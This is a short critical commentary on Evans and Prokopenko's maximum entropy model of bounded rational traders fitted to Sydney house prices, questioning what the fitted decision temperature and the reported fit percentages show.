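In a market, each trader faces the combined effect of many others. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) describes traders who decide whether to buy or sell based on returns, which their decisions also affect. The traders' policy has the familiar exponential form, with a *decision temperature* $T = 1/\beta$. In one version of the model, each year's shares of buyers and sellers become the prior for the next year.

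Evans and Prokopenko fitted the model to house prices in Greater Sydney from 2006 to 2019. With the previous year's choices as the prior, the temperature rose during the growth years before 2015 and fell in 2016, when the market turned. They interpret this as traders relying on past beliefs while prices rise and paying more attention to current returns when the trend reverses. A precise agent does need to move further from its prior after a reversal. But fitting the data also requires a low temperature when the prior no longer suits them, so the drop may reveal little about how carefully people were thinking.

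They also argue that such priors are particularly useful in crises and reversals, and cite 2016, when the model explained 95% of the variation in returns with last year's choices as the prior and 84% with an even prior. But in 2008, the year with the lowest average returns, the model explained 78% with last year's choices and 95% with the even prior.

The feedback in this model is also much simpler than mutual adaptation. Evans and Prokopenko inferred individual decisions to buy or sell from the distribution of returns instead of observing them, and assumed that choices and returns balance within each period. The model can therefore describe a market after traders and prices have adjusted to each other, but it can't show whether their responses to one another caused the boom or the reversal.
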